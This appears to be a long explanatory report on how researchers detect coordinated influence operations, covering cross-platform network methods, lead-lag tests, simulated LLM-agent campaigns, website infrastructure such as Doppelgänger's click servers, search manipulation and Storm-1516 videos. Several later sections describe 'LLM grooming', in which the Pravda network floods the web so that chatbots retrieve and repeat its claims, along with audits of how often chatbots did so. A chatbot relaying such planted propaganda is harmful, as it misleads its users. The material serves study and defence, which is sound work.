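Many methods count a match only if both accounts acted within a certain time of each other. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) quotes the usual reasoning that different people often share the same link, but are unlikely to do so repeatedly within a short time of each other unless they coordinate. It also describes how Pacheco's team linked accounts that had retweeted a tweet within 10 seconds of its appearance. The team was looking for accounts that spread propaganda against the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation.

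Researchers have not agreed on how short the time window should be. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 125 papers and found windows from one second to more than a week. A program that divides the day into separate one-hour windows will miss a pair of posts at 13:59 and 14:01. Overlapping windows catch such pairs but take more computing.

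Researchers also tend to choose the similarity threshold arbitrarily, according to the survey. A threshold that suits one dataset may be too strict or too lenient for another, because the typical similarity between accounts depends on the platform, the topic and the kind of action. Mannocci and colleagues add that the field has no standard statistical model of how alike independent users would be. In many studies, researchers therefore judge for themselves, without a statistical test, whether accounts are more alike than chance would explain.

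### Join keys between platforms

A Telegram channel and an X account have no identifier in common, even if the same person runs both. Names sometimes connect accounts, as with the "BlackToLive" accounts that the IRA ran on Twitter, Reddit, Tumblr, Medium and YouTube, but operators can use a different name on each platform. Cross-platform studies therefore mostly link accounts by what they post.

Links are the most convenient key for joining data across platforms because a web address is usually the same wherever someone posts it, although shortened and altered links complicated the 2017 study. In *Cross-Platform State Propaganda* (2020), Golovchenko, Buntain and colleagues used the links in IRA tweets to study the agency's activity across Twitter and YouTube.

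Images take more work to match because Twitter gives every uploaded picture a new address, even if it is a copy. Pacheco's team therefore matched pictures by their mix of colours.

Narratives can be a key for linking accounts that make the same claim in different words, although a Telegram essay and a one-line post on X are hard to compare. Timing is the weakest key on its own because thousands of unrelated accounts are active in any given minute. It mainly strengthens a match based on other evidence, as when OpenAI noticed accounts from two Chinese clusters quoting the same stranger's tweet within a few hours.

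### X, Facebook and Telegram before the 2024 election

The most detailed attempt to build a network across platforms is *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (Cinus, Luceri and Minici, 2024), which covers posts about the US election from May and June 2024. It compares accounts by the links they shared, first within each platform and then between platforms, using TF-IDF and cosine similarity as in the example above. It compares texts only within a platform, because message formats differ too much between platforms.

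The researchers had no list of known operations, so they set the thresholds for the link network from its own structure. They gradually removed weak connections and poorly connected accounts until the remaining groups suddenly became dense, with most accounts in a group connected to most of the others.

| | Telegram | X | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels, accounts or pages in the data | 15,537 | 178,379 | 6,137 |
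| Flagged for similar text | 57 | 221 | 16 |
| Flagged by any method | 233 | 764 | 25 |

The largest cross-platform cluster consisted of Telegram channels and X accounts, while the flagged Facebook pages were mostly separate from it. The cluster's members often linked to partisan American sites, most often The Gateway Pundit (23,513 shares).

Cinus and colleagues also found possible signs of foreign interference. The flagged Telegram channels made up about 1 percent of those in the data but posted nearly half of all links to Russian state-affiliated media, in more than 2,000 messages. None of the channels belonged to a media organisation. This is good evidence that a small group did much of the promotion, but weak evidence that Russia directed it. Many of the coordinated channels also promoted conspiracy theories about vaccines and 5G, and people who distrust mainstream news may share Russian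 media without anyone asking them to.

A group of 19 X accounts shows the same difficulty. They shared 880 links to foxnews.com and only 13 to the next most common site. TF-IDF gives little weight to an article that everyone shares, but it weights individual URLs rather than whole sites. Nineteen devoted viewers who each post dozens of minor Fox News stories would therefore get high similarity scores even if they had never been in contact.

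All 16 Facebook pages that the team flagged for similar text belonged to The Young Turks, a left-leaning American news network. The method correctly found coordinated pages, but a media company posting its stories on several of its own pages is not an influence operation. The text method would also have flagged some accounts in almost any dataset, because it kept pairs of accounts with a similarity of at least 0.95, then flagged the 0.5 percent of accounts with the best connections to other well-connected accounts.

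The link and text methods found almost entirely different accounts. The overlap was 1.3 percent on Telegram, 0.5 percent on X and zero on Facebook, or about seven accounts in total. An investigator who tried to reduce false alarms by flagging only accounts that both methods found would have had almost none left. AI-written text was also an inconsistent sign of coordination. It was more common among flagged accounts than among others on Telegram, but less common on Facebook.

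Later cross-platform work has not solved these problems. In their May 2026 study of Telegram and Reddit, Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that three Telegram channels had high coordination scores at the same time during US-Ukraine diplomacy. A major news event can raise several channels' scores at once even if the channels are not coordinating.

### When one platform leads another

If an operation tries out messages on one platform before using them on another, activity on the first should rise before activity on the second. Researchers use lead-lag tests to look for this pattern.

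A common version is the Granger test. A statistical model first predicts this week's number of tweets from the numbers in earlier weeks. The researcher then adds an earlier week's Reddit posts to the model:

tweets this week = a + b × tweets last week + c × Reddit posts last week + error

If c is clearly different from zero, last week's Reddit posts improve the prediction, and Reddit "Granger-causes" Twitter. Despite the name, the test shows only that one series helps predict another.

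Lukito (2020), in *Coordinating a Multi-Platform Disinformation Campaign*, tested for Granger causality between the IRA's activity on Facebook, Twitter and Reddit from 2015 to 2017. The agency's Reddit activity Granger-caused its Twitter activity within a week. Lukito suggested that staff might have used Reddit for "trial ballooning", to find out which messages worked before tweeting them.

A Quartz article by the study's author gives examples of the IRA posting the same material on Reddit and then on Twitter. On 2 June 2016 the IRA's Reddit account Maxwel_Terry posted a link to a left-leaning blogger's article about refusing to vote for Hillary Clinton. Three days later @MissouriNewsUs, one of the agency's Twitter accounts, posted the same link and message with the hashtag #NeverHillary. The BlackToLive accounts also posted material from their website to Reddit, then to Twitter four days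 later.

These examples show that staff reused material, but the trial-balloon theory is true only if they chose messages that had done well on Reddit, and a test of weekly totals can't show that. The agency also posted only about 12,600 times on Reddit, compared with nearly 1.9 million English-language tweets, so material from Reddit could account for only a small part of the Twitter campaign unless staff reused each item many times. The two series might have risen together for another reason, such as a new assignment that the Reddit staff started first.

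A Hawkes process is a more detailed model that works with individual posts. Each post temporarily raises the chance of further posts, on the same platform or elsewhere:

posting rate now = background rate + what remains of the boost from each earlier post

Suppose people on one platform post a certain link at a background rate of 0.1 times an hour, and an IRA tweet from earlier in the day currently adds 0.3 to that rate. If someone posts the link now, the probability under the model that the tweet prompted the post is 0.3 / 0.4, or 75 percent. Adding up these probabilities over many posts gives an estimate of how many the IRA caused.

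In *Who Let The Trolls Out?*, Zannettou and colleagues fitted such models to 48,497 links that Russian accounts had shared on Twitter. They followed the links through more than two million posts on Twitter, Reddit, the social network Gab and 4chan's politics board, /pol/. They attributed 1.9 percent of the posts on Gab, 1.29 percent of those by other Twitter users and 1.08 percent of those on /pol/ to the Russian accounts' influence. An earlier study, *Disinformation Warfare*, used the same kind of model and found no substantial influence on other platforms except for news from RT. *Characterizing the Use of Images in State-Sponsored Information Warfare Operations* (2019) applies the model to images instead of links.

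The Russian accounts' effect looks larger relative to how much they posted. Every 100 of their posts led to about ten posts by other Twitter users and three on Gab. The Twitter figure is probably too low, since the researchers had only a 1 percent sample of other users' tweets.

The Russian accounts influenced other users less than those users influenced them. The model attributed 7 percent of the Russian accounts' own posts to other Twitter users and 4 percent to Reddit. In *Leaders or Followers?*, Balasubramanian, Bilgic and colleagues (2022) also looked for cases in which the IRA followed others, comparing its use of trending terms with that of other groups, including journalists, in more than 38 million tweets. The agency tweeted often about military affairs, political scandals and violent attacks but rarely led the conversation on these topics.

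These results are a good reason not to infer a common operator when one group of accounts leads another. The activity of ordinary Twitter and Reddit users often led the IRA's, but those users did not run the agency. Agency staff could read and copy public posts, as anyone can. Users on two platforms can also react to the same event at different speeds, so that one platform always seems to lead even if nobody on the other reads it. Lukito could interpret the lead as one organisation's internal workflow only because the companies had already identified the accounts on both sides.

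Two accounts can have the same operator even when neither posts first, since software can post to two platforms at once. A lead in timing is better evidence of a common operator when the second account could not have seen the first one's post, for example because the post appeared in a private group.

### Tests on simulated AI campaigns

Some researchers study artificial campaigns instead of real ones. Antonakaki and Ioannidis mixed invented Telegram channels with real ones, and theirs is the most useful of these studies for judging detectors. They compared texts and also tested two signals that don't depend on wording.

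Two detectors each worked only when a campaign behaved in the way they measured. The first looked for channels that had posted the same link within an hour. It found campaigns perfectly when their channels shared a link but was useless otherwise. The second looked for channels that often posted in the same two minutes. Its AUC was 0.95 to 0.97 when the campaign's channels posted almost simultaneously, but 0.42 to 0.54, no better than guessing, when they spread their posts over several hours.

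The researchers also simulated the genuine channels, using AI agents modelled on 100 real ones. In some runs, a few of these agents saw the campaign's posts in their feeds. They rarely forwarded the posts, but they started repeating the campaign's claims in their own. In each of two runs of one campaign, 15 of the simulated genuine channels repeated its claims, in 46 posts in one run and 31 in the other. When the agents could not see the campaign's posts, none repeated its claims.

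In each of those two runs, the text detector wrongly flagged roughly 65 ordinary channels, 11 of which had picked up the campaign's claims. If real people behave similarly, the more successful a campaign is, the harder it will be to separate its accounts from the people it has persuaded.

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents would coordinate without being told how. The simulated network had 40 ordinary agents and 10 campaign agents, which had to promote a candidate and a hashtag. In one version, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third, they regularly agreed on a strategy. The researchers ran each version three times.

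| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint strategy | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the posts they reshared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Similarity of the text they wrote | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Share of reshares that went to other campaign agents | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |

Orlando and colleagues emphasise that knowing their teammates made the agents almost as coordinated as planning together did. The first column matters more for detection. It shows that agents that did not know their teammates already looked far more alike than the ordinary agents, apparently because they had the same goal and similar instructions. A coordination network could therefore find a group of AI agents that never communicate, but it might equally find a group of strangers who want the same candidate to win.

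The simulation can't show how often that would happen, because the researchers did not test a detector. The comparison with ordinary agents also makes the campaign agents easier to distinguish. Half of the ordinary agents agreed with the campaign and half opposed it, so about half of all possible pairs of them were political opponents, who would naturally share different things. A fairer comparison would have used only the 20 ordinary agents who agreed with the campaign.

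*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated much larger campaigns, with 10,000 AI "civilians" and 1,000 operators. Each of two designs was run 13 times with the operators and 13 times without them. On a ten-point scale, the campaigns moved the civilians' average views in the intended direction by 0.132 points for support for eating insects, 0.130 for trust in Russia and 0.336 for distrust of public institutions. One further run showed that the software can handle 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators.

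A language model rated how persuasive each post was, and a formula turned that rating into a change of view. Those shifts therefore depend on the formula's assumptions and are not evidence that real campaigns persuade people. Olejnik and colleagues state clearly that they are not estimating real-world persuasion. They also did not test detection. They calculated a coordinated-posting score, which was 1.000 in every run with operators, but gave no score for genuine groups such as fan clubs, which a detector would have to distinguish from operators.

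In a simulation, researchers know exactly which accounts belong to the campaign, so a single campaign that escapes detection shows that the detector can miss campaigns of that kind. It is much harder to show by simulation that a detector works, because its false alarms depend on how ordinary users behave, and simulated users can behave very differently from real ones. This difference is largely why the text detector did much worse among simulated Telegram channels than among real ones.

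Antonakaki and Ioannidis compared their simulated channels with the real ones, which few such studies do. The daily numbers of simulated and real posts about the conflict had a correlation of 0.86. But on the first day of the Iran–Israel war in June 2025, the simulated number only doubled, while the real number rose more than tenfold. A detector tuned on the simulation could easily misclassify the real reaction to a war as a campaign.

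The simulated campaigns also made up an unrealistically large share of the accounts. The share was 20 percent for Orlando's team, 9 percent in the main IO Factory runs and about 5 percent in a typical Telegram test. Campaign accounts are much rarer on a real platform, so the same detectors would be far less precise there.

### Activists and fans also coordinate

All of these methods find accounts that act alike, but many people act alike openly and for good reasons. Mannocci and colleagues mention sports fans, protest movements and public agencies that share emergency information. In June 2020, teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve tickets for a Trump rally in Tulsa that they did not intend to attend. In January 2021, small investors on Reddit worked together to drive up GameStop's share price. A network built from either group's posts might be as dense as one built from an influence operation's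 posts.

One reply is that influence operations are more tightly synchronised than genuine movements. According to Mannocci and colleagues, short time windows often work for detecting inauthentic groups, while spontaneous movements are more loosely synchronised and need longer ones. This distinction was probably useful when operations relied on automatic retweets, but it is less useful now, since the timing detector missed simulated Telegram campaigns that posted hours apart. Genuine channels can also forward messages very quickly. In the real Telegram data, one in ten forwarded messages appeared on the second channel within about two minutes.

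Finding a coordinated group and judging it are separate tasks. Mannocci and colleagues recommend that investigators first detect coordination, then ask whether the members misrepresent themselves and whether they do harm. The last two questions can have different answers. Arab Spring protesters hid their names from governments that might have punished them, while some hate groups organise under their members' real names.

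Malkamäki and colleagues add a test of covertness, based on whether a group is open about what it is doing. The Young Turks pages would count as open, since looking at them was enough to connect them to the company. The test also protects people who need to be anonymous, because a dissident who posts without a name has not deceived readers in the way that IRA staff did when they posed as Tennessee Republicans.

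This answers the objection convincingly in principle, because it focuses on the deception that defines an influence operation. It is harder to apply from outside. Fifty accounts that complain about a data centre may belong to fifty residents or to one office, and their public posts may look the same either way. The evidence that would show who runs them, such as login addresses or an AI company's logs, is usually private.

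Even companies that have such records don't always agree on how to classify a campaign. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against the Tulsa campaign as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, since it involved no fake accounts and did not aim to mislead Facebook users. Google and Twitter classified Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda campaign against Hong Kong's democracy movement, as an influence or information operation, but Reddit considered the material low-quality and one-sided, not a violation of its rules.

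## Links, websites, search results and chatbot answers

A language model can fill a hundred websites with different articles in an afternoon, but each site still needs a domain name, a server and some way for readers to find it. Setting up a site leaves records with the companies that sell domain names, host websites and issue security certificates. Rewording the articles does not change these records, and outsiders can look up many of them.

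### What two websites may have in common

A domain is a site's name, such as blackmattersus.com. Its registration record shows when it was bought and who sold it, although sellers now usually hide the buyer's name. The domain name system lists the server that the name leads to, and some companies archive old entries.

A certificate lets a browser encrypt its connection to a site. The firms that issue certificates record them in public logs, and one certificate can cover several sites. Many site owners add an analytics tag, a piece of code that counts visitors and contains an account number. Anyone can read that number in the page's source code.

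Links also leave traces, including redirect chains and referral records. A redirect chain is the series of addresses a browser passes through between a click and the final page. Anyone can follow one by clicking the link. Referral records are harder to get because the site's owner, its analytics company or the browser maker holds them.

| Two sites share | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|
| Registration date and seller | Large sellers register thousands of names a day |
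| Server address | A hosting company put many customers on one machine |
| Certificate | The host covers several customers with one certificate |
| Analytics number | The same designer built both, or someone copied a page's code |
| Step in a redirect chain | Both use the same link shortener or advertising service |
| Referring page | One popular post linked to both |

### From one domain to a group of sites

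Suppose a resident of Lakeport reports a news site called the Lakeport Herald, which nobody in town has heard of. (The site and all the figures are invented.) An investigator looks up its server and finds 1,999 other sites at the same address. Only 11 of them, or about 0.6 percent, belong to the same operation as the Herald, so the shared address is weak evidence of a connection. It would be strong evidence if the sites were on a private server that hosted only 14.

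The investigator then keeps only the sites whose domain names came from the same seller on the same day as the Herald's. Nine of the operators' 11 sites pass, because the operators bought most of their names together. If one in 1,000 unrelated sites also passes, that adds about two false matches, for a total of about 11 candidates, nine of which belong to the operators.

Next, the investigator reads the pages' code. The Herald and six of the nine sites have the same analytics number, and so do five on another server. Four of those five also pose as local newspapers. The fifth belongs to a bakery that has nothing to do with the operation but whose owner hired the same freelance designer. The owner may be able to name the designer, who may know who paid for the newspapers. The investigator still hasn't found two of the operation's sites on the first server, because the operators bought those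 names on a different day.

Someone who clones a newspaper's page may also copy its analytics tag, and a search for that tag would then falsely connect the fake site to the newspaper.

Starting from new registrations is much harder than starting from a suspicious site. According to PBS News' *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats* (2026), the security company Check Point found about 1,300 new domains containing "election" and 2,957 containing "vote" in January 2026. An operation that had bought 12 of them would account for about 0.3 percent of the total. A search for "vote" can also match names that contain "devoted".

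Many of the dishonest sites found in such a search are set up to make money. Eppley (2026) reports in *Donor beware* that the domain-data company WhoisXML API found 270 domains related to political campaigns in Georgia. Many seemed to be scams with no connection to the candidates, including fake merchandise shops.

### Doppelgänger's own click records

Cloned newspapers are easier to find because their domain names imitate those of real newspapers. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Germany Targeted by the Pro-Russian Disinformation Campaign "Doppelgänger"* (2024) dates the campaign to the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Its operators bought domains such as spiegel.ltd and welt.pm and copied the design of the German news outlets Der Spiegel and Die Welt. They also used at least four versions of the French newspaper Le Parisien's name, ending in .pm, .re, .top and .wf.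 The security company Recorded Future (2025) advises organisations to search for such lookalikes of their own names. That search would miss the campaign's invented outlets, such as kaputteampel.com, whose name means "broken traffic light" and mocks Germany's governing coalition of the time.

The best evidence of how many readers the campaign reached comes from its own servers. Bavaria's domestic intelligence office, the BayLfV, obtained data from two of them covering May 2023 to July 2024, and published its analysis in *Interne Details zu russischer Desinformationskampagne „Doppelgänger“*. Both servers ran Keitaro, commercial software that advertising agencies use to measure ad campaigns. One server handled the operation's links on X, and the other handled its links on Facebook. A person who clicked a link went first to a redirect page, then to Keitaro, which recorded the click, and finally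 to the article.

The operators created 7,983 entries in Keitaro, which sent readers to articles on several hundred sites. The software had automatically deleted older click records, so the surviving ones begin on 1 November 2023. They contain 828,842 clicks over 250 days, or about 3,300 a day across all the target countries, which included Germany, France, the United States, Ukraine and Israel. This is an average of about 104 clicks per entry, but the true average is probably higher because some entries predate the surviving records.

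Even articles with many clicks seemed to lose their readers within 24 hours, so the operators had to keep supplying new articles. They created 337 entries in the last week of May 2024, but only 30 in the week of Russia's Victory Day holiday earlier that month.

The BayLfV concludes that the campaign reached more than 750,000 users, but the log counts clicks, and one person can click many times. The operators also tested links themselves, so the first recorded click on an article often came from a Russian internet address. Keitaro was meant to distinguish people from bots, but the BayLfV does not separate the two in its total.

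The redirects solve a problem from the 2017 study, in which visits to well-known news sites could not count as contact with the IRA. Doppelgänger's operators also sent people to genuine articles that suited their message, including some in the Berliner Zeitung and the Jerusalem Post, and to a press release from Germany's statistics office. Those clicks passed through Keitaro, so each is evidence of contact with the campaign.

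The same list of destinations would make a bad seed list because it includes genuine sites such as Reuters and the Brookings Institution. An investigator who treated every destination as part of the operation would accuse hundreds of real publishers. The BayLfV stresses that it does not accuse the owners of the genuine sites of spreading Russian propaganda or of knowing that the campaign used their work.

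The operators tried to keep investigators out. They blocked lists of internet addresses and filtered visitors by location, language settings and browser type, partly to stop the platforms' own scanners from reaching the articles. Someone who followed a link from the wrong country might therefore never have seen the article. The operators also placed their domains behind Cloudflare, an American company that relays traffic for many websites. Looking up a domain's server would have returned Cloudflare's address instead of theirs, so an investigation like the Lakeport one would have failed at its first step.

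Their mistakes were more revealing. One operator typed "св" instead of "cd", a common Linux command, because the two pairs of letters share keys on a Russian keyboard. They also share keys on a Ukrainian keyboard, so the error alone is weak evidence of a link to Russia. But most of the administrators' connections also came from Russian networks.

Until 11 July 2024, the operators managed the X and Facebook servers from separate groups of internet addresses. Then someone logged in to the Facebook server from an address in the X group, after several failed attempts, and made a full backup. That login allowed investigators to link the two halves of the campaign. The security organisation Qurium had just exposed the server in a report, and the BayLfV thinks the operators feared that the hosting company would shut it down.

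The Doppelgänger campaign continued after it was exposed. In January 2025, weeks before a national election, Euronews (2025) reported that the German non-profit CeMAS had found hundreds of posts on X with signs of the campaign.

### Links that lift a site in search results

The IRA was trying to influence search results years before the "women scientists" prompt. Vitaly Bespalov, whom the agency hired in 2014, said it gave him an article about Ukraine and told him to rewrite it 20 times, keeping about 70 percent of the text each time. The versions were published on websites made to look Ukrainian, and he said the aim was to get them to the top of search results.

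*Search engine manipulation to spread pro-Kremlin propaganda* (Williams, 2023) recounts Bespalov's story and describes a Carnegie Mellon University study of how such sites gain visibility. The researchers compared 31 think tanks, including "pseudo think tanks", their term for pro-Kremlin sites that mix research with propaganda and mainly address Western readers. For each, they collected the 1,000 domains that linked to it most often and the 1,000 search phrases for which it ranked highest on Google.

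Links from other sites, known as backlinks, matter because search engines treat them as a sign that a page is worth reading.

| Group | Backlinks | Average position on Google |
|---|---|---|
| US conservative think tanks | 14.1 million | 7 |
| Western European think tanks | 4.6 million | 11 |
| Pseudo think tanks | 22.1 million for one site, Global Research | 34 |
| Russian think tanks | 1 million | 35 |

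One domain, Distinctionsmatter, supplied more than 6.6 million of the links to Global Research. It had no advertisements and no information about its author, so it seems to have had no purpose other than producing links. The researchers found similar signs in 13 of the 15 domains that linked to the think tanks most.

The links do not seem to have led to good rankings. If Google shows ten results per page, position 34 is on the fourth page, and Williams cites an analysis in which 92 percent of search clicks went to the first page. Google may have been penalising the sites for their suspicious links, as Williams suggests. We can't tell from the averages whether it was, because each group ranked for different phrases and some phrases have more competition than others.

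The researchers also measured how much the same domains promoted two think tanks by taking the smaller of each domain's two link counts and adding up the results. A domain with 100 links to one think tank and 40 to the other would contribute 40. Global Research had the highest total, but the Heritage Foundation and the American Enterprise Institute, both well-known conservative institutions in Washington, came third and fifth. Anyone can link to a website without its owner's permission, so links from the same domain are poor evidence that two sites cooperate.

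### New sites and rare searches

A site can rank well without millions of backlinks if nobody else has written about the subject. Researchers call a search for which few reliable pages exist a data void. The pseudo think tanks in the Carnegie Mellon study ranked for phrases such as "neutron bomb in Yemen", which a serious news organisation would have little reason to cover.

An operator can create a data void by inventing a scandal and giving it a distinctive name. A search engine could look for this by checking whether a site only a few weeks old ranks first for a phrase that hardly anyone used before. This is a weak signal on its own, because a new restaurant's website also ranks first for the restaurant's name. The evidence is stronger if the phrase describes a scandal, no other outlet has confirmed it, and accounts with no obvious connection start linking to the same page on the same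 day. A small local paper with a genuine scoop might still fit this pattern for a few hours.

A sudden rise in impressions needs similar care, since a prompt like the one for "women scientists" can cause it. Outsiders can run a search to see where a page ranks, but only the search company knows how many people saw the result.

### Answers without a click

Chatbots and AI search summaries make these records less complete. A chatbot with web access runs a search, retrieves some pages and writes an answer from them. The reader may read a false claim in the answer and never open the page it came from. The site's owner might see a visit from the AI company's software, but would see no referral and would not know how many people read the answer. A browser log like Microsoft's would contain only a visit to the chatbot.

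*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes sites of unknown origin that targeted important US House races in October 2026. ChatGPT drew on the sites in its responses, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Someone who tested only one company's product could therefore badly misjudge how much exposure the sites got.

Most of the debate about propaganda in chatbots concerns Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network mainly republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots instead of people, a tactic researchers call "LLM grooming".

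In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites for reliability, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's false claims 33 percent of the time. They also quoted John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, telling a conference of Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". The speech is good evidence that someone had proposed this tactic to officials, but weak evidence that the Pravda network was following it.

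Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure a few weeks later. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times each in Manchester and four times each in Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Twenty-one answers (5 percent) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8 percent) cited a Pravda site, and nearly all of these came from Microsoft's Copilot. Thirty of the 34 did not use the link to support the claim, but about a third of those 30 presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which could make it look like an ordinary news source.

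The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap between 33 and 5 percent. Alyukov and colleagues used five of NewsGuard's prompts, five of their own about similarly obscure claims, and three about claims that major outlets had already debunked:

| Prompts | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard's own | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Other obscure claims | 160 | 20 (13%) |
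| Widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |

They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. But their audit was small and covered fewer chatbots than NewsGuard's.

Alyukov and colleagues concluded that data voids, not grooming, explained the citations. They argued that if grooming had worked, Pravda links should have appeared in answers to all kinds of prompts. That follows only if grooming works equally well for every kind of prompt. A network that publishes 10,000 articles a day will fill many gaps in coverage, and operators who want to influence chatbots should expect to succeed mainly on obscure subjects. The same pattern would therefore appear whether or not they had chosen those subjects deliberately. The researchers acknowledge that someone can create a void artificially, and Ridl, a site that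 publishes analysis of Russia, argues that the two sets of findings are compatible.

The audit is better evidence about how much grooming achieves than about whether anyone is attempting it. It is also weak evidence about what the models were trained on, because a chatbot that cites a Pravda page found it by searching that day, and the page may not have been in the training data.

A newer test suggests that chatbots handle most state propaganda fairly well. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NPR, 2026). Half the questions were neutral, and half assumed that the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. About three-quarters of the answers debunked the story.

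The chatbots also left the false stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. NPR counted search results as a failure only when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

Some answers were hard to classify. For example, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point, which never published it. A pro-Russian video had impersonated the magazine. The answer warned that no government had confirmed the claim, but only in its sixth paragraph.

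None of these percentages measures exposure. Google fairly objected that the test questions were rare. A chatbot could fail every question about an obscure rumour without misleading anyone if nobody asked about it. Estimating exposure would require knowing how many people asked each question and what answers they received, and only the AI companies have that data. Outsiders also can't always repeat a test. After NPR sent Microsoft the searches on which Bing's summaries had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for them.

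### Storm-1516 and videos without a website

An operator can avoid nearly all the signals from web infrastructure by posting text or video directly on a social media platform. These posts have no domain, certificate or redirect to examine, and people who watch the video in their feed leave no referral.

The Russian network that Microsoft calls Storm-1516 often works this way. Microsoft's *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts* describes the network's outlandish fake videos about Kamala Harris during the 2024 presidential campaign. PolitiFact reports that Linvill and Warren, who had earlier sorted the IRA's Twitter accounts, linked the network to the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian group with ties to the IRA.

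In October 2024 a video appeared to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up ballots marked for Trump. Fortune (2024) reported that researchers had connected it to Storm-1516, which some of them call CopyCop. In a statement published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2024), three US agencies attributed the video to Russian actors. They based this on intelligence that the public could not examine and on earlier Russian activity, including other videos, which the public could compare with this one.

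The network has also used websites. VSquare, an investigative outlet, describes a false claim that 750,000 Kenyans would qualify for fast-track German citizenship. The claim led back to one of Dougan's sites and also appeared on a Telegram account with more than 180,000 followers, where over 50,000 people saw it. In that case, an investigator could start from the site, but its visitor records would omit anyone who read only the Telegram post.

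In October 2026, Bond reported in *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* that Kremlin-backed groups were renewing tactics from earlier elections. A few days later, an Associated Press story published by MPR News, *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), described two fake videos about Democratic candidates for the US Senate. One imitated a newscast and attributed invented allegations about Sherrod Brown of Ohio to a former intern, using her real name and picture. The other showed a supposed former student of James Talarico of Texas speaking to the camera. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes, concluded that someone had probably used AI to generate or manipulate both.

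Linvill attributed the videos to Storm-1516 partly because they resembled its earlier work. He also found that the accounts sharing them had shared its older material. This is seed expansion using an account's sharing history as the join key, and it doesn't require a website. A shared history is weaker evidence than a shared private server, because a sincere supporter or a paid promoter might share material from several unrelated sources. Linvill therefore called Storm-1516 only the likely source.

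X removed the original posts and suspended the accounts behind them, but copies remained online, some with hundreds of shares. Investigators could match the copies by their images. Finding who first uploaded the video is harder, because X holds the login and upload records, and anyone who saves the video and posts it again creates a new upload record.

When an operation places articles in real outlets, the web infrastructure belongs to innocent publishers. A registration search on the outlets that ran the "Bogus Bylines" articles would have led to their publishers, not to Iran. The emails that offered the articles, any payments, and the supposed authors' other work are better evidence. If the operators then promote such an article through their own redirects, as Doppelgänger's operators did with genuine news stories, investigators can identify the promotion but cannot tell from it who placed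 the article.

A video can also reach search results and chatbot answers without help from its makers. Lawfare describes how Storm-1516's stories spread through fringe outlets until AI systems that summarise the web begin to reinforce them. By then, many of the pages a chatbot retrieves may belong to people who believed the story, so tracing their domains would lead an investigator to the operation's audience.

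## Who holds the data and who may join it

X's login and upload records might show who first posted a Storm-1516 video, but nobody outside the company can search them. Most other records of influence operations are also private, and each company has only those from its own service.

Suppose that the operators of the Lakeport Herald, the invented local news site, write its articles with a commercial chatbot and promote them from false social media accounts. Six kinds of holder would then have part of the evidence:

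| Holder | What it has on the operation | What it could share for a join |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Requests, finished articles, logins | Article texts, login addresses |
| Domain seller or web host | Payments, logins, the customer's other sites | A list of those sites |
| Social platform | Logins and devices behind the accounts, impressions of each post | Account names, links, impression counts |
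| Search company | Impressions and clicks for each page | Page addresses with counts |
| Browser maker | Visits, and the pages they came from | Page addresses with counts |
| Outside researcher | Public posts, pages and domain records | A seed list and the reasons for it |

Several of these joins concern only the operators. A social platform that receives five article texts from an AI company can search its posts for them without examining anyone's reading habits. Measuring an audience is more intrusive. On an average day in the 2017 study, only about 1 in 40,000 people in the browser log clicked on anything from the IRA, but the researchers had to search everyone's visits.

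### Access since the 2017 study

The 2017 study depended on Microsoft's logs and on lists that Congress published. Outsiders still cannot use logs like these, and such lists now come mainly from companies' own reports. Twitter began publishing archives of state-run accounts in 2018 but stopped after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022.

Public posts have become harder to study. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for monitoring public posts on its platforms (Ortutay 2024, *Meta axes misinformation monitor CrowdTangle despite watchdog warnings ahead of U.S. election*). Tens of thousands of people had used it, while Meta had reportedly admitted only several hundred researchers to its replacement, the Meta Content Library, according to Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an ‘invaluable’ research tool*. A joint investigation described in Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta is getting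 rid of CrowdTangle* found the new tool less transparent and less accessible. CrowdTangle was useful for finding suspicious pages and posts in the first place, but it could not have replaced the 2017 logs because it had no records of logins or of what people did after leaving Facebook.

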